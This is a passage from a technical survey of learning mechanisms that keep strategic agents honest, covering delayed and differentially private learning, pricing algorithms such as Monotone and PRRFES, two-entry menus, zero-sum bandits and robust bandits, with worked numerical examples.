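They assume that there are finitely many types, each with a positive probability, and that the agent draws its type independently in each round. No two types may have the same preferences or exactly opposite ones, and each type must have a single best action in every situation. There must also be menus that still induce honest reports after any small change. In the two-bonus example, by contrast, the worker's cost of effort never changes.

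The result is mainly about very long games. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Wu and colleagues consider this growth unavoidable. The delay is also a limitation. Because the principal doesn't know γ, it uses a delay of at most about (log T)² rounds, which is long enough for any fixed γ below 1 once T is large enough. In a game of a million rounds, however, the delay is at most 191 rounds. For γ = 0.99, the formula for ε then gives 14.7, more than the agent could lose in any single round when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. To reduce ε to 1/T, the game would have to last about 10^45 rounds. A principal who knew γ could choose a longer delay.

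### Limiting the influence of each response

A principal can also discourage lying by limiting how much any one response affects later terms. One way to measure this effect is differential privacy, which statisticians use to publish results that reveal little about any individual. A randomised procedure is η-differentially private if changing one entry in the data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η, which is about 1 + η when η is small.

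To bound the gain from a lie, fix the agent's plan for all later rounds, and let W be its expected later payoff after an honest response. Suppose a lie can raise the probability of any later course of events by a factor of at most e^η. The expected payoff after the lie is then at most e^η × W, so the agent gains at most

(e^η − 1) × W.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, W is less than Tγ, so the gain is less than (e^η − 1)Tγ, or about ηTγ. This bound holds for every later plan. In the two-bonus example with γ = 0.99, W is at most 49.5 and a refusal loses the worker at least 0.1, so the worker will be honest if no single response can change the probability of any later event by more than about 0.2%. Explore-then-commit does not meet this condition, because the 58th refusal is certain to change the bonus.

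Multiplicative weights, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far), comes closer. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one response changes each total by at most 1 and each weight by a factor of at most e^η, so it changes the probability of any option by a factor of at most e^(2η). But this bound applies to each later round separately. Because the response remains in the totals for the rest of the game, its effects could add up.

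*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) avoids this build-up in repeated auctions. The seller groups past results into sums so that each bid enters only about log T of them, then adds random noise to the sums. The noise hides the effect of a single bid on all later rounds.

They also point out that changing one bid changes many entries in the data, because bidders who see different prices will later make different bids. A common error is to argue that only one entry changes and that privacy therefore limits the effect. Their proof instead treats everything that happens after a bid, including the bidder's own reactions, as a calculation based on the noisy sums. Since one bid hardly affects those sums, it hardly affects anything calculated from them.

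Limiting a bidder's influence on future prices is not enough if lying costs the bidder nothing now. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who faces a price of 0.3 gets the same result by bidding 0.4 as by bidding 0.8, so even a tiny future benefit makes the lower bid worthwhile. To make lying costly, the seller sets a random price with a small probability α. If the bid is more than 2α from the true value, the random price may fall between the two, and the lie costs the bidder at least α³/2 on average. Huang and colleagues choose the noise so that the future gain from lying is smaller than this cost, which keeps all bids within 2α of the true values.

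The method learns slowly. With α = 0.05 and bidders who each appear at most ten times, one bid can change later probabilities by only about three parts in a million. The seller's regret per round is of order α after about 10/α⁴ rounds, which is 1.6 million if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, show that a weaker form of privacy is enough. Each round's choice only needs to be private on its own, a condition that multiplicative weights already meets. The proof works backwards from the last round, where a lie has no future benefit. In any earlier round, an agent who will be honest afterwards changes only one entry by lying, so the gains in later rounds add up to at most about η times the agent's horizon.

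To make lying costly, their principal sometimes uses a penalty mechanism, under which any false report costs the agent at least β. If it does this with probability λ, and later choices are η-private, honesty is best whenever λβ is at least 4η times the horizon, provided that the other agents are honest too. The regret is at most of order

(log N + 1/β) × √(αT),

where N is the number of mechanisms the principal considers and α now stands for the agents' horizon. For an agent who appears only a few times, the horizon is at most the number of appearances.

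This method also works without money. In one example, a government decides each day where to send mobile clinics, and residents report where they live. A resident might give a false location to bring future clinics closer to home. The possible reports have to be discrete, because the penalty for a lie shrinks toward zero as the lie gets smaller.

Huh and Kandasamy compare their method with *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, a 2019 paper by Jacob Abernethy and colleagues that uses the stronger form of privacy to sell a limited supply of identical items. In that auction, bidding close to one's true value is an equilibrium given each buyer's beliefs about the others. Huh and Kandasamy's guarantee does not depend on such beliefs and holds even if agents can see all earlier reports. They also note that the 2019 regret bound becomes meaningless if the number of times a buyer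 can take part grows with T, while theirs remains useful as long as that number grows more slowly than T.

### The price of being slow

A slow principal earns less while it learns, even if the agent would have been honest. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since the lower bound for pricing shows that some buyer always causes regret of order Tγ. The delayed methods for pricing exceed that amount only by logarithmic factors, but running separate copies can lead to far more regret.

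A slow principal also reacts late to real changes. Suppose the worker's cost of effort in the two-bonus example rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the worker honestly refuses the low bonus. With a delay of 761, the employer keeps offering that bonus for another 760 rounds and misses out on the 228 it could have earned by paying 0.7. If costs change more often than once every 761 rounds, the employer's terms may be out of date most of the time.

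This matters especially when discounting represents the risk that the agent will leave. With γ = 0.99, an agent stays for 100 rounds on average, and the chance that it is still there 761 rounds later is about 0.05%, so the principal will almost always use the response on a different agent. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that a departing agent's replacement comes from the same population.

The principal must also keep its promise to ignore recent responses, even when they show that its current terms are bad. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party who passes on the agent's responses only after the delay. An employer who saw every response immediately would be tempted to use it, which would bring back the ratchet effect.

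Delay deters a fully patient agent only if it lasts until the game is almost over. In the 1,000-round example, a worker who values all rounds equally loses so little by lying that the employer would have to postpone its decision until only 14 rounds were left. Privacy does not help either against a patient agent who takes part in every round. Huh and Kandasamy adapt the lower bound for pricing to a single buyer whose value can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in each round. Any posted-price method that keeps this buyer honest has a worst-case regret of at least a quarter of the buyer's horizon.

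But privacy can work when many patient agents each take part only occasionally. If each bid has a tiny influence, a buyer who appears in 10 auctions out of a million can gain very little by lying, no matter how much that buyer cares about the future. Delay doesn't protect the learner in this case, because a buyer who doesn't discount future rewards is willing to wait for them.

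## Prices, contracts and menus that make lying expensive

Delay and privacy both reduce what an agent can gain from a lie. A principal can also choose terms that make the agent give up more when it lies. Theorists have developed this idea most fully in pricing, where a seller repeatedly offers a good to the same buyer, who values it at a fixed amount v between 0 and 1.

Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8, its discount factor is 0.9 (an effective horizon of 10 rounds) and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. A seller who knew the value could earn 8,000. Since a price of p corresponds to a bonus of 1 − p, the example also applies to an employer who may offer any bonus and a worker whose effort costs 0.2.

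### Lowering the price a little after each refusal

If a seller treats every refusal as final, a single lie can greatly lower all later prices. Under Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm, the buyer gains much less from each refusal. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a factor β after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each purchase. Amin and colleagues set β to √T/(1 + √T), where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, β is 100/101, so each refusal lowers the price by about 1%.

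Once the buyer has accepted a price, it keeps accepting. To see why, suppose it buys at p, refuses p in the next round, and buys again later. It could have refused first and bought second, at a price of βp, without affecting any later price. Buying first can therefore be the better order only if v − p ≥ γ(v − βp), which means that

p ≤ v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ).

Later prices are no higher than p, so they meet this condition too. A buyer who refuses and then buys would thus do at least as well by buying first and refusing afterwards. Repeating this swap moves all the refusals to the end of the game, where they bring the buyer nothing.

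The buyer therefore only has to decide when to start buying, and in a long game it does best to start at the first price that meets the condition. In the example, the threshold is about 0.735. An honest buyer would refuse 23 times and then pay 0.795, while the strategic buyer refuses 32 times and then pays 0.727. The seller earns about 7,250, so its strategic regret is 750. In the equivalent bonus problem, the employer starts at zero and raises the bonus in small steps, and the worker refuses until it reaches 0.273, although 0.2 would cover the cost of effort.

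Amin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

√T × (4vTγ + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

which is of order Tγ√T. In the example this is 3,237, more than four times the actual loss. The seller doesn't need to know γ to use this algorithm, but the guarantee is useful only if the buyer's horizon is short compared with √T.

A seller who does know γ can choose a better β, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina show in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that regret can then be of order √(TγT) + √T. With the β they use in their simulations, each refusal in the example lowers the price by only 0.3%. The buyer refuses 80 times and then pays 0.776, and the regret falls to 300.

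However, a seller who only lowers the price until the first purchase must have regret of at least order √T, even with an honest buyer. If the price takes K steps to fall from 1 to 1/2, the average step is 1/(2K). Small steps waste many rounds on refusals, while large ones may take the price well below the buyer's value, and it stays there after the purchase. The two losses balance when K is of order √T.

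### Testing prices for longer than necessary

Amin and colleagues also consider a buyer whose value changes at random from round to round, and a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices. Their Phased algorithm runs in phases of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In a phase of L rounds, the seller first offers each price for about L^α rounds, where α is between 0 and 1. For the rest of the phase, the seller charges the price that earned the most in those rounds.

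UCB tries an inferior price only about log T times, which is enough to measure an honest buyer's demand. The Phased algorithm tests each price for longer so that misleading the seller takes more refusals. Ignoring logarithms, lying stops being worthwhile once a test lasts longer than the buyer's horizon. That happens when L^α exceeds Tγ, so phases shorter than about Tγ^(1/α) rounds may teach the seller nothing. The tests themselves cost about T^α in total, which gives a regret of

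Õ(T^α + Tγ^(1/α)).

If α is 1/2 and the horizon T is 1,000 rounds, the second term is a million. Raising α to 3/4 reduces it to 10,000 but increases the loss due to testing from T^(1/2) to T^(3/4).

Longer tests would also help the employer in the two-bonus example. At γ = 0.99, the worker gains by refusing when each test lasts 100 rounds. With tests of 200 rounds, the worker would have to refuse 115 times, losing 2.92 for a later gain of 0.72, so the worker is honest. The employer's regret falls from 400.6 to 80, all of it from paying the high bonus during the longer test.

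The proof requires the buyer's demand to change smoothly with the price. Suppose instead that the buyer's value is always 0.8 and the seller tests prices of 0.799 and 0.4. A buyer who refuses 0.799 loses only 0.001, but the seller loses a sale worth 0.799. The buyer can therefore hide its willingness to pay at almost no cost, however long the test lasts. If demand is smooth, the buyer's value is rarely just above any given price, so lies that cost the buyer little have little effect on the seller's estimates. The seller doesn't need to know how smooth demand is, and the regret bound depends only logarithmically on the smoothness.

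### Repeating a refused price

A seller can also make each refusal more expensive by offering the same price again. Suppose it lowers a price p only after the buyer has refused it r times in a row, and never by more than d. A buyer who accepts now gains v − p immediately. One who refuses gets nothing for r rounds, then at most v − p + d in each later round. Refusing therefore pays only if

v − p < γ^r/(1 − γ) × (v − p + d).

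With γ = 0.9 and r = 29, v − p is therefore less than 0.89d. Suppose the buyer has accepted 0.5 and refuses 0.75, and the seller will not go below 0.5 again. Even if the refusal is a lie, the buyer's value must be below 0.973. But with a single refusal, the buyer could have any value, because the later gain might be up to nine times the gain in one round.

In the two-bonus example with γ = 0.99, the employer could start at 0.3 and switch to 0.7 only after 161 refusals in a row. The worker would then lose slightly more by refusing than the higher bonus would later be worth, so the employer would earn the full 700. A worker whose effort really cost 0.5 would refuse all 161 times, and the employer would lose about 48 by waiting.

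Mohri and Muñoz Medina add these repetitions to the fast search whose regret with an honest buyer is of order log log T. That search starts a new phase after each refusal and needs only about log log T phases, so the repetitions don't add too much regret.

Once the buyer refuses a price, the seller never offers a higher one, so a successful lie lasts for the rest of the game. To keep the total damage small over T rounds, r has to be about Tγ log T, and the regret is of order Tγ log T log log T. In simulations, this method consistently did better than Monotone, even when the seller didn't know γ. The simulated buyer could mislead the seller only by imitating an honest buyer with a lower value, so these tests did not cover every manipulation.

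Alexey Drutsa's *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) removed the extra factor of log T. In its algorithm, PRRFES, the seller later tries prices above the one the buyer refused. A lie then lowers the price only until the next phase, so r no longer has to grow with the length of the game.

In each phase, the seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses. The seller then repeats the refused price, returns to the last accepted price for a while, and starts the next phase from there with smaller steps. With an honest buyer whose value is 0.8, the first five phases go as follows.

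| Phase | Step | Highest price accepted so far | Price refused | Rounds at the accepted price before the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 0.797 | 0.801 | 256 |
| 5 | 1/65,536 | 0.79999 | 0.80000 (rounded) | 65,536 |

If a strategic buyer refused a price of 0.75 in the second phase, the seller would return to 0.5 for four rounds. It would then raise the price in steps of 1/16 and could soon reach 0.75 again.

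Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, gives an explicit bound. If r is large enough that a refusal at p proves v − p < d, as with 29 refusals above, the regret is at most

(rv + 4) × (log₂ log₂ T + 2).

In the running example, this is 156 for 10,000 rounds and 172 for a million. The seller can use fewer repetitions if it accepts weaker evidence from each refusal. For γ = 0.95, Drutsa calculates that r can fall from 72 to 59, although the other constant in the bound then rises.

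PRRFES also does not require the seller to know how long the game will last. Drutsa proves that without this knowledge, a seller who treats refused prices as permanent limits can have regret proportional to T, even if it repeats each price before giving up on it. This happens whenever the buyer can get the seller to lower its opening price twice.

A seller can avoid that problem by never lowering the price. *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer* (Drutsa, 2018) presents an algorithm in which the price starts at zero and can only rise, and regret is again of order log log T. A purchase leads to a higher price, so the buyer has to refuse a good price now if the next one would be too high. Unusually, the proof requires the buyer to be patient, with a discount factor above about 0.62. A less patient buyer might accept the good price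 and then refuse all the higher ones.

### Menus with two entries

With a posted price, the seller learns that its price is too high only by losing a sale. A menu can reveal the buyer's value at a lower cost. Zuo first considers a myopic buyer who can choose any probability a of receiving the good and pays a²/2 for it. A buyer who values the good at v gets a payoff of va − a²/2, which is highest when a equals v. A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore chooses a probability of 80%, and the seller learns the value in one round.

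A patient buyer would choose a lower probability to appear less interested. Pretending to have a value of 0.7 would cost it only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 in that round. Zuo's main method therefore uses a simpler question, repeated until lying is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value lies in an interval that starts at s and has width δ. It offers two entries:

- the good with probability 1 − δ, for a payment of (1 − δ)s
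- the good for certain, for a payment of s + δ²/2.

The buyer's expected payoff is (1 − δ)(v − s) from the smaller entry and v − s − δ²/2 from the larger one. The larger entry is better by

δ(v − s) − δ²/2 = δ(v − m),

where m = s + δ/2 is the midpoint of the interval. A myopic buyer therefore chooses the larger entry exactly when its value is above the midpoint.

At first, the interval runs from 0 to 1. A buyer who chooses the smaller menu entry gets nothing and pays nothing, while one who chooses the larger entry gets the good for 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.3 from the larger entry and chooses it. The seller then keeps the upper half of the interval plus a margin of δ/8, here 0.125, below the midpoint, so the new interval runs from 0.375 to 1.

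The midpoint is now 0.6875. The smaller entry gives the buyer a 37.5% chance of the good for 0.141, and the larger one guarantees the good for 0.570. The buyer would gain 0.159 from the smaller entry and 0.230 from the larger one, so the buyer again chooses the larger. The next interval runs from 0.609 to 1.

The midpoint of that interval is 0.805, so the buyer is almost indifferent and would lose very little by lying. The margin makes such a lie harmless. The seller keeps the values from 0.756 to 1 if the buyer chooses the larger entry and those from 0.609 to 0.854 if it chooses the smaller one, and both ranges contain the buyer's true value of 0.8.

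An employer could offer a similar choice between more work at a lower bonus and less work at a higher one. At the second step, the worker could take on every project for a bonus of 0.43, or 37.5% of the projects for a bonus of 0.625. A worker whose effort costs 0.2 would choose every project, while one whose effort costs 0.5 would choose 37.5%. Zuo points out that the probability in the lottery can also stand for a share of a divisible good or a level of service.

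To keep a patient buyer honest, the seller repeats each menu for a whole phase. If the buyer switches entries during the phase, the seller permanently stops selling to them. To mislead the seller, the buyer must therefore choose the wrong entry in every round of the phase.

If the buyer's value is outside the margin, it is at least δ/8 from the midpoint, so the wrong entry loses the buyer at least δ²/8 per round. After a phase of D rounds, the lie can gain it at most 1 per round. Honesty is therefore best if

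γ^D/(1 − γ^D) ≤ δ²/8.

For γ = 0.9, this requires 21 rounds in the first phase, 30 in the second and 38 in the third. (Zuo leaves the constant unspecified, but 1/8 is small enough when values lie between 0 and 1.) As the interval narrows, the two entries become more alike and lying costs the buyer less per round, so later phases must be longer.

The seller can use longer phases because its own losses also shrink as the interval narrows. Even if the buyer chooses the smaller entry, the good then sells almost every time at nearly the buyer's value, and the seller's regret is less than 2δ per round. Each phase shrinks the interval to 5/8 of its width, while in this example each phase is only about nine rounds longer than the last. The losses therefore add up to a limited total, about 146 here, however long the game lasts. In general, regret is of order Tγ, which matches the lower bound.

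### How the methods compare

The table gives the order of each method's regret and, where the constants are available, the guarantee for the running example. The menu's figures hold for any value between 0 and 1, and the others hold for a value of 0.8. All the rates are for a buyer with a fixed value, except the rate for phased pricing, which is for a buyer whose value varies at random.

| Method | Order of regret | Bound, 10,000 rounds | Bound, 1 million rounds | What the seller must know |
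|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Tγ√T | 3,237 | 32,358 | T |
| Monotone with a better β | √(TγT) + √T | – | – | T and γ |
| Phased | T^α + Tγ^(1/α), up to logarithms | – | – | Neither |
| Fast search with repeated prices | Tγ log T log log T | 340 | 610 | T and an upper limit on γ |
| PRRFES | Tγ log Tγ log log T | 156 | 172 | An upper limit on γ |
| Delayed search (Haghtalab and colleagues) | log T + Tγ log Tγ | – | – | An upper limit on γ |
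| Two-entry menu | Tγ | 146 | 146 | γ |

If γ is constant, regret is of order log log T under PRRFES and does not grow with T under the menu. No posted-price algorithm can match the menu's bound, because a seller who can only post prices incurs regret of order log log T even with an honest buyer. In practice, log log T grows so slowly that the difference hardly matters. Menus help more when buyers are patient. With γ = 0.99 and a million rounds, regret is guaranteed to be at most about 2,700 under PRRFES and 1,500 under the menu.

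### Learning from other buyers

All these methods make lying expensive for a buyer. With several buyers, the seller may instead be able to remove the reason to lie. Amin and colleagues note that this happens if the prices each buyer sees depend only on the responses of earlier, different buyers.

Suppose an employer has ten workers with the same cost of effort and sets each worker's bonus according to how the other nine respond. A worker who refuses 58 times at the low bonus gives up 5.8 and gains nothing, because those refusals affect only the other workers' pay. This method protects the employer even if the workers are fully patient, so it avoids the lower bound for a single agent. But it works only if the other workers' costs are informative about the worker's own. If one worker's effort costs 0.2 and the others' costs 0.5, the employer will offer that worker too much.

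The workers can defeat the scheme by acting together. If all ten refuse the low bonus 58 times, the employer concludes that effort is expensive, and each worker gains 320 later. A worker who broke the agreement would do even better, keeping the 5.8 and still getting the higher bonus, so the group would need a way to enforce the agreement, as the #DeclineNow drivers did.

Auctions usually mix a bidder's own data with those of its rivals. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) describes two common remedies. In the Yahoo field experiment, the researchers ignored the highest bid in each auction when estimating bidders' willingness to pay, but they didn't formally analyse how this affected incentives. Sellers also pool data from different kinds of advertising space so that each bid matters less, but this can lead them to set the wrong minimum price.

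Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a simpler rule for a seller who doesn't know whether its goods are of a high or low type. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever is greater. The minimum starts low and rises permanently as soon as anyone bids above a set threshold.

A bidder with a high value could bid below the threshold to keep the minimum low, but this works only if no one else bids above the threshold. If each of ten rivals has an independent 30% chance of a value above the threshold, the chance that none does is under 3%. With enough competition, honest bidding is therefore close to the best response when the others are honest. In numerical examples, the rule raised revenue by up to 23% over the best fixed minimum. The gain is small if the two types of goods attract similar bids, and there is none if the seller already knows the distribution of values.

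Huang and colleagues extend their privacy method to several bidders per round. A bid can then influence rivals' results and therefore their later bids, so the seller must also limit how much each bid affects the other bidders' outcomes in the same round. The proof assumes that bidders see only their own results, which fails if they share information.

The method also needs a very large market. To keep regret to 10% of the highest possible revenue, the number of copies for sale in each round must be at least about 1,000 times the square root of the number of bidders, ignoring logarithms and constants. Bidders can then outnumber copies only if more than a million take part in each round.

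*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) instead deals with the bidders separately. In each round, the seller offers one bidder a price it might accept and sets everyone else's minimum price so high that no future gain could make up for paying it. For example, if no discount factor is above 0.9, a minimum of 10 is enough. The seller runs PRRFES with each bidder in turn and gradually drops those whose values are too low. The regret is still of order log log T, measured against selling to the highest-value bidder at its full value in every round.

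This approach sets each bidder's price using only that bidder's own past bids, so the bidders can differ from one another. But a bidder's bids still affect its later prices, so the seller again has to rely on the bidders' impatience.

### Where these methods break down

Most of these methods require the buyer's value to stay the same. Under PRRFES, the seller never offers a price below one the buyer has already accepted. If the buyer's value fell from 0.8 to 0.7 after the buyer had accepted 0.797, the seller would not make another sale. Phased pricing allows for random variation around a stable average, but not for a lasting change partway through a phase.

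Most of the methods also depend on an upper limit for the buyer's patience, γ. If the seller assumes γ is 0.9 and repeats each refused price 29 times, but γ is really 0.99, the repetitions do little to deter lying. The seller would need 528 repetitions to get the protection that 29 give when γ is 0.9.

Drutsa also extends the guarantee to buyers who become less patient as the game goes on, but not to those who become more patient. Suppose a buyer who becomes more patient gives a payoff in round t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). All payoffs from round t + r onwards have a combined weight of 1/(t + r), which is less than the weight of the payoff in round t only if r is more than t². By round 100, the seller would have to repeat a refused price more than 10,000 times to keep the later payoffs from outweighing the current one.

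The searches also require that only one number be unknown. A buyer's refusal shows that their value is below the price, give or take a margin. If a worker's cost of effort and chance of success are both private, a refusal could mean that the cost is high or that effort seldom leads to a bonus, so the employer can't simply discard half of an interval. Zuo leaves open whether the equivalence between menus and direct questions extends to several buyers or to types with more than one dimension.

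The penalties work only if the buyer believes the seller will carry them out. In the menu scheme, a seller who catches the buyer switching entries must refuse to trade for the rest of the game, even though it could still earn at least the lower end of the interval in every round. With thousands of rounds left, both sides would gain by resuming trade. A buyer who expects the seller to give in has little reason to fear the penalty, so a seller who can't commit to the scheme can't rely on the buyer to choose honestly.

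## Learning against the worst case

Delays and penalties deter an agent who pursues its own payoff and is not too patient. A principal who cannot count on either trait can instead try to learn enough to earn the most it could guarantee itself whatever the agent did. This approach also covers agents who misunderstand the terms or would accept a loss to hurt the principal.

### Zero-sum games with unknown payoffs

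In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose a patrol and a smuggler each choose one of two routes every night, without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same route, the patrol catches the smuggler with probability 2/3 on the first route and 1/3 on the second. A patrol that always watched the first route would catch nobody, because the smuggler would take the second. But if the patrol watches the first route with probability 1/3, it catches the smuggler with probability 2/9 whichever route the smuggler takes. No other probability guarantees a higher chance of a catch, so 2/9 is the value of the game.

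*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) studies a player who doesn't know the payoffs and has to learn them by playing. After each round, both players see the two actions and a noisy payoff. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is T times the value of the game minus the learner's expected total reward. The opponent may know the payoffs, the learner's algorithm and the probabilities the learner will use in the current round, but not the action the learner draws from them.

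The main algorithm is a version of UCB. The learner keeps an optimistic estimate of the payoff for each pair of actions, and in each round it plays the strategy that would guarantee the most if these estimates were correct. Suppose the patrol estimates that it catches the smuggler with probability 0.8 if both choose the first route and 0.5 if both choose the second, and it knows that it catches nobody if they choose different routes. It then watches the first route with probability 0.38, which by its estimates would catch the smuggler at least 31% of the time. If the smuggler takes the second route, the patrol actually catches the smuggler 20.5% of the time, slightly below the game's value of 22.2%.

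The patrol can't keep losing this way. Its estimates are too high, so the 31% catch rate it expects is at least the true value of the game. If the estimates were right, it would catch the smuggler that often whatever the smuggler did. If it catches the smuggler less often, it must have overestimated a pair of actions that the players actually use, and each time they use that pair, the patrol observes it again. The smuggler can keep an estimate inaccurate only by avoiding the pair, and then the error doesn't lower the catch rate.

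The regret is of order √(mkT), up to logarithmic factors, where the two players have m and k actions. If the opponent has only one action, the game is an ordinary bandit problem, so no algorithm can achieve a better rate than √T in the worst case.

This argument requires optimism. Thompson sampling, another popular bandit method, draws a random guess from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best strategy for that guess. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a game in which the learner gets 0 if the players choose different actions and loses 1 if both choose their second action. If both choose their first action, the learner gets either 1 or −1, which it considers equally likely.

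If the true payoff is 1, the learner should always play its first action, which never loses. An opponent who knows this always plays its second action, so the learner never observes the uncertain payoff. In half the rounds, the learner guesses that the payoff is −1 and follows the best strategy for that case, which is to choose between its two actions by coin toss. It therefore plays its second action in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, for as long as the game lasts. An optimistic learner would assume the payoff was 1 and avoid the loss.

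EXP3 also has low regret against the value of the game, because whatever the opponent plays, some fixed action would have earned at least that value on average. However, EXP3 ignores the opponent's actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the optimistic methods did better in experiments on random games.

Faster learning is possible in any fixed game. The patrol's payoffs come from *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023), which proves that UCB's regret in this game can be of order √(T log T), even without noise, while other algorithms achieve log² T. Over a million rounds, these are about 3,700 and 190, ignoring constant factors. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the log² T rate to games with any finite number of actions. Zhang's learner adjusts its strategy after each of the opponent's actions, so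 that if the opponent favours some actions, the learner earns extra reward that offsets its estimation errors. The constant factor depends on the game, and the learner must see the opponent's actions. If it sees only its own reward, regret of order √T is unavoidable.

### When the learner cannot list the agent's actions

A principal often doesn't know which actions the agent can take, let alone which one it took. Kosoy therefore describes the agent's possible behaviour with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. Kosoy first called the resulting problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits.

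An urn shows what a credal set can express. Suppose it contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. If a correct bet pays 1, then in the worst case a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black alone or yellow alone is worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3.

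In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every option x. The learner knows which hypotheses are possible but not which is true. In each round, it chooses an option x(t), nature picks a distribution from the credal set for that option, and the learner sees an outcome y(t) drawn from it. The reward r(x(t), y(t)) is a known function of the option and the outcome. The guaranteed value of an option is

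v(x) = the smallest expected reward over all distributions in h(x),

where h is the true hypothesis. If V* is the largest guaranteed value of any option, the learner's maximin regret is

T × V* − the expected total reward.

An ordinary bandit is the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution. In general, nature can choose a different distribution each time, based on the current option and everything that has happened so far. For example, someone could recolour the black and yellow balls after each bet. "Nature" can therefore stand for a worker who sees the bonus before responding and remembers all the earlier ones. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of an automated investor whose rivals learn from its past trades.

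Appel and Kosoy prefer maximin regret to hindsight regret partly because it makes more problems learnable. They cite a family of problems with several steps per round, in which hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Maximin regret avoids this because it measures the learner only against what the learner could have guaranteed.

### Learning the rule behind the behaviour

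The learner in this model sees a full outcome as well as its reward, because it may learn little about the credal set from the reward alone. Suppose an employer can hire a contractor for 2 a day or do something else that is sure to earn 1. The contractor works either 4 or 8 hours a day and can divide them between building and checking in any way. An hour of building is worth 1 to the employer, and an hour of checking 0.5.

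If the contractor works 8 hours, the worst case is a full day of checking, which leaves a profit of 2. If it works 4 hours, the worst case is a profit of 0, so the employer should choose the alternative. A profit of 2 on the first day doesn't show which hypothesis is true, because it could come from 4 hours of building or 8 hours of checking. The total number of hours worked does show this, however the contractor divides them between building and checking.

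The learner can use optimism here too. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it assumes the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays the best option for it. As long as the average outcome fits this hypothesis, the learner earns at least that guaranteed value, which is at least V*. If the average outcome clearly doesn't fit, the learner rejects the hypothesis. So if the learner keeps earning less than V*, it will soon rule out a hypothesis. Kosoy proves that regret grows in proportion to √T for a class of problems that includes ordinary linear bandits.

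The learner never has to discover the whole credal set. Suppose an hour of checking tires the contractor more than an hour of building, so the rule is

hours of building + c × hours of checking = H,

where the employer knows neither c nor H. If the contractor only ever builds, the employer never learns c. It doesn't need to, because c affects profit only if the contractor does some checking, and the employer will then see the results.

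### Which problems a learner can solve

Appel and Kosoy ask which sets of hypotheses are learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps maximin regret to order T^p for some p below 1. Their answer depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly how much a well-chosen strategy can still lose per round while gaining very little information, of order ε², about which hypothesis is true. The hypotheses are learnable if this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can make good enough forecasts, but not if the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

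Forecasting is harder than usual because a forecast can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the true hypothesis is that an option's reward is at least 0.7. The reward is always 0.8, but the learner keeps forecasting 0.9. That forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so a learner that checked only for consistency would never correct it.

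The solution works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the learner's forecast when the hypothesis rules it out. Another, pessimistic bettor bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. The learner chooses its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth cannot change. If it often made forecasts that the true hypothesis ruled out, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually win more than this total, which is impossible. The same reasoning limits how often the forecasts can be too optimistic.

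This method improves several earlier bounds. In robust linear bandits, regret grows in proportion to the number of unknown dimensions instead of its square. In a standard type of robust problem with several steps per round, regret grows with the number of rounds T as √T instead of T^(2/3). The general theory is less precise: if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, for example, it shows only that the best possible regret is between about √T and T^(3/4). The algorithms may also take impractically long to run.

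In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), motivated by AI alignment, look for algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning computation doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. They find one for the case where the options and outcomes each form a ball (a disc in two dimensions), the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations determine which average outcomes each option allows. The solutions to these equations must do more than touch the edge of the outcome ball, because otherwise a tiny error could greatly change which outcomes seem possible.

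A simple version of the learner divides the game into blocks of n rounds and plays one option throughout each block. It keeps a region of option–outcome combinations that it treats as possible, and chooses options by their worst-case reward within that region. If a block's average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner enlarges it only about log n times.

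A block that enlarges the region can cost up to about n, but there are few such blocks. In the others, random noise in the average costs about 1/√n per round. Total regret is therefore of order

n + T/√n,

up to logarithmic factors, which is T^(2/3) when n is T^(2/3).

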